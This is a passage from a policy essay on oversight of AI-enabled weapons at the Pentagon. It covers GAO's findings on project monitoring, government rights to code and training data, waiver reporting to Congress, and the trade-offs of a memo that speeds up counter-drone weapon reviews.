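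A GAO report of October 2026 suggests that ordinary AI projects get patchy oversight. GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four of the officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

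Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Still, monitoring matters a great deal for a learned component because its accuracy can fall when the enemy or the weather changes.

Congress may also spread testing across more organisations. A Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its testers would know the technology well, but they would work for the command that wants the weapons. The proposal may not survive, since congressional support for a new autonomous warfare command looked weak in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For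 Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### Access to code and data

Reviewers can do little to assess a system if its supplier won't let them inspect it. Under Instruction 8430.01, Pentagon offices should by default seek unlimited rights to source code, documents and algorithms, which would let the government use, change and share them for any purpose. If they can't get unlimited rights, they should seek rights limited to government purposes. Contracts must also give the government access to suppliers' performance figures and the data behind them.

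An old weapon may be tied to a decades-old contract that didn't include rights to the software, and a new instruction cannot change that contract. The Army might, for example, own a turret but not the code that moves it.

Reviewers need more than source code to assess a learned component. With only a working copy of a recognition model, they can test it on pictures and count its mistakes, but they cannot see whether the training images included any tractors or whether the supplier tested the model on pictures it had already learned from. The instruction's list of items to obtain does not include training data or model weights by name, so a buyer should add both to the contract.

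The June memorandum orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from quietly replacing a model that lawyers had reviewed, but it does not entitle a reviewer to see how the model works.

### What Congress gets to see

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and the waiver's expected length. The act also adds legal reviews to the reports on lethal autonomous weapons that the previous year's act required.

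The waiver notices will not cover most upgrades. Semi-autonomous weapons and exempt autonomous ones don't need a waiver because they don't need senior approval. The turret could go through its first three upgrades and start shooting drones by itself without triggering a notice. Congress would learn more from a yearly list of weapons that became exempt or moved between categories. The Pentagon should already have much of this information, since the directive calls for officials to document each decision that a weapon needs no senior approval.

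Congress may matter more now because the other checks are mostly internal. The June memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for how the military uses AI, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out.

### When delay costs lives

Officials argue that slow approval can kill people too. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon promised an "AI-first" force and created a board that can waive internal requirements not set by law. Hegseth told troops in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force told Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone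 pursuits*, that it would not accept a "slow-moving bureaucracy".

A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September applies this argument to weapons that shoot down drones. Lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the danger of waiting as well as that of using the weapon, and officials can give temporary approval if tests show a low or manageable risk. Hegseth reissued the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed.

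The argument for fielding a weapon before full testing is strong when the threat is real and the weapon works. Suppose drones kill one soldier a month at bases without a new gun kit, and the kit would prevent half of those deaths. A six-month delay for testing would mean three more deaths. If fielding the kit without full tests carried a 10 per cent chance of shooting down a helicopter with ten people aboard, that would mean one expected death, and the Army should hurry. At a 50 per cent chance, it would mean five expected deaths, and the Army should wait.

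Nobody can know whether the chance is 10 or 50 per cent without tests. A few weeks of well-chosen trials might settle it. The Army could also field the kit at once on a base that friendly aircraft avoid, since the memo allows that kind of limited approval.

Some of the memo's changes would save time at little risk. If the Navy has already tested a radar, the Army gains little by repeating the same tests for the same use. The ten-day limit is riskier for a learned component. Lawyers can read a file in ten days, but they need to be able to send it back if it lacks test results for towns or snow. The ten days start only once they have the information they need, so the limit is safer if they feel free to say that they don't have it yet.

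The memo also makes refusing a request harder than approving one. An official who refuses must send the task force a signed explanation, while ExecutiveGov's account mentions no similar duty for an official who approves. Requiring a signed reason for both decisions would add very little delay, and after an accident investigators would know what the approving official had believed about the weapon.

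The case for speeding up reviews, like the case for automatic fire, is weaker for the turret that searches for trucks than for a gun that defends a base against drones. If officials want faster reviews that are just as rigorous, halving the test office's staff seems unlikely to help.
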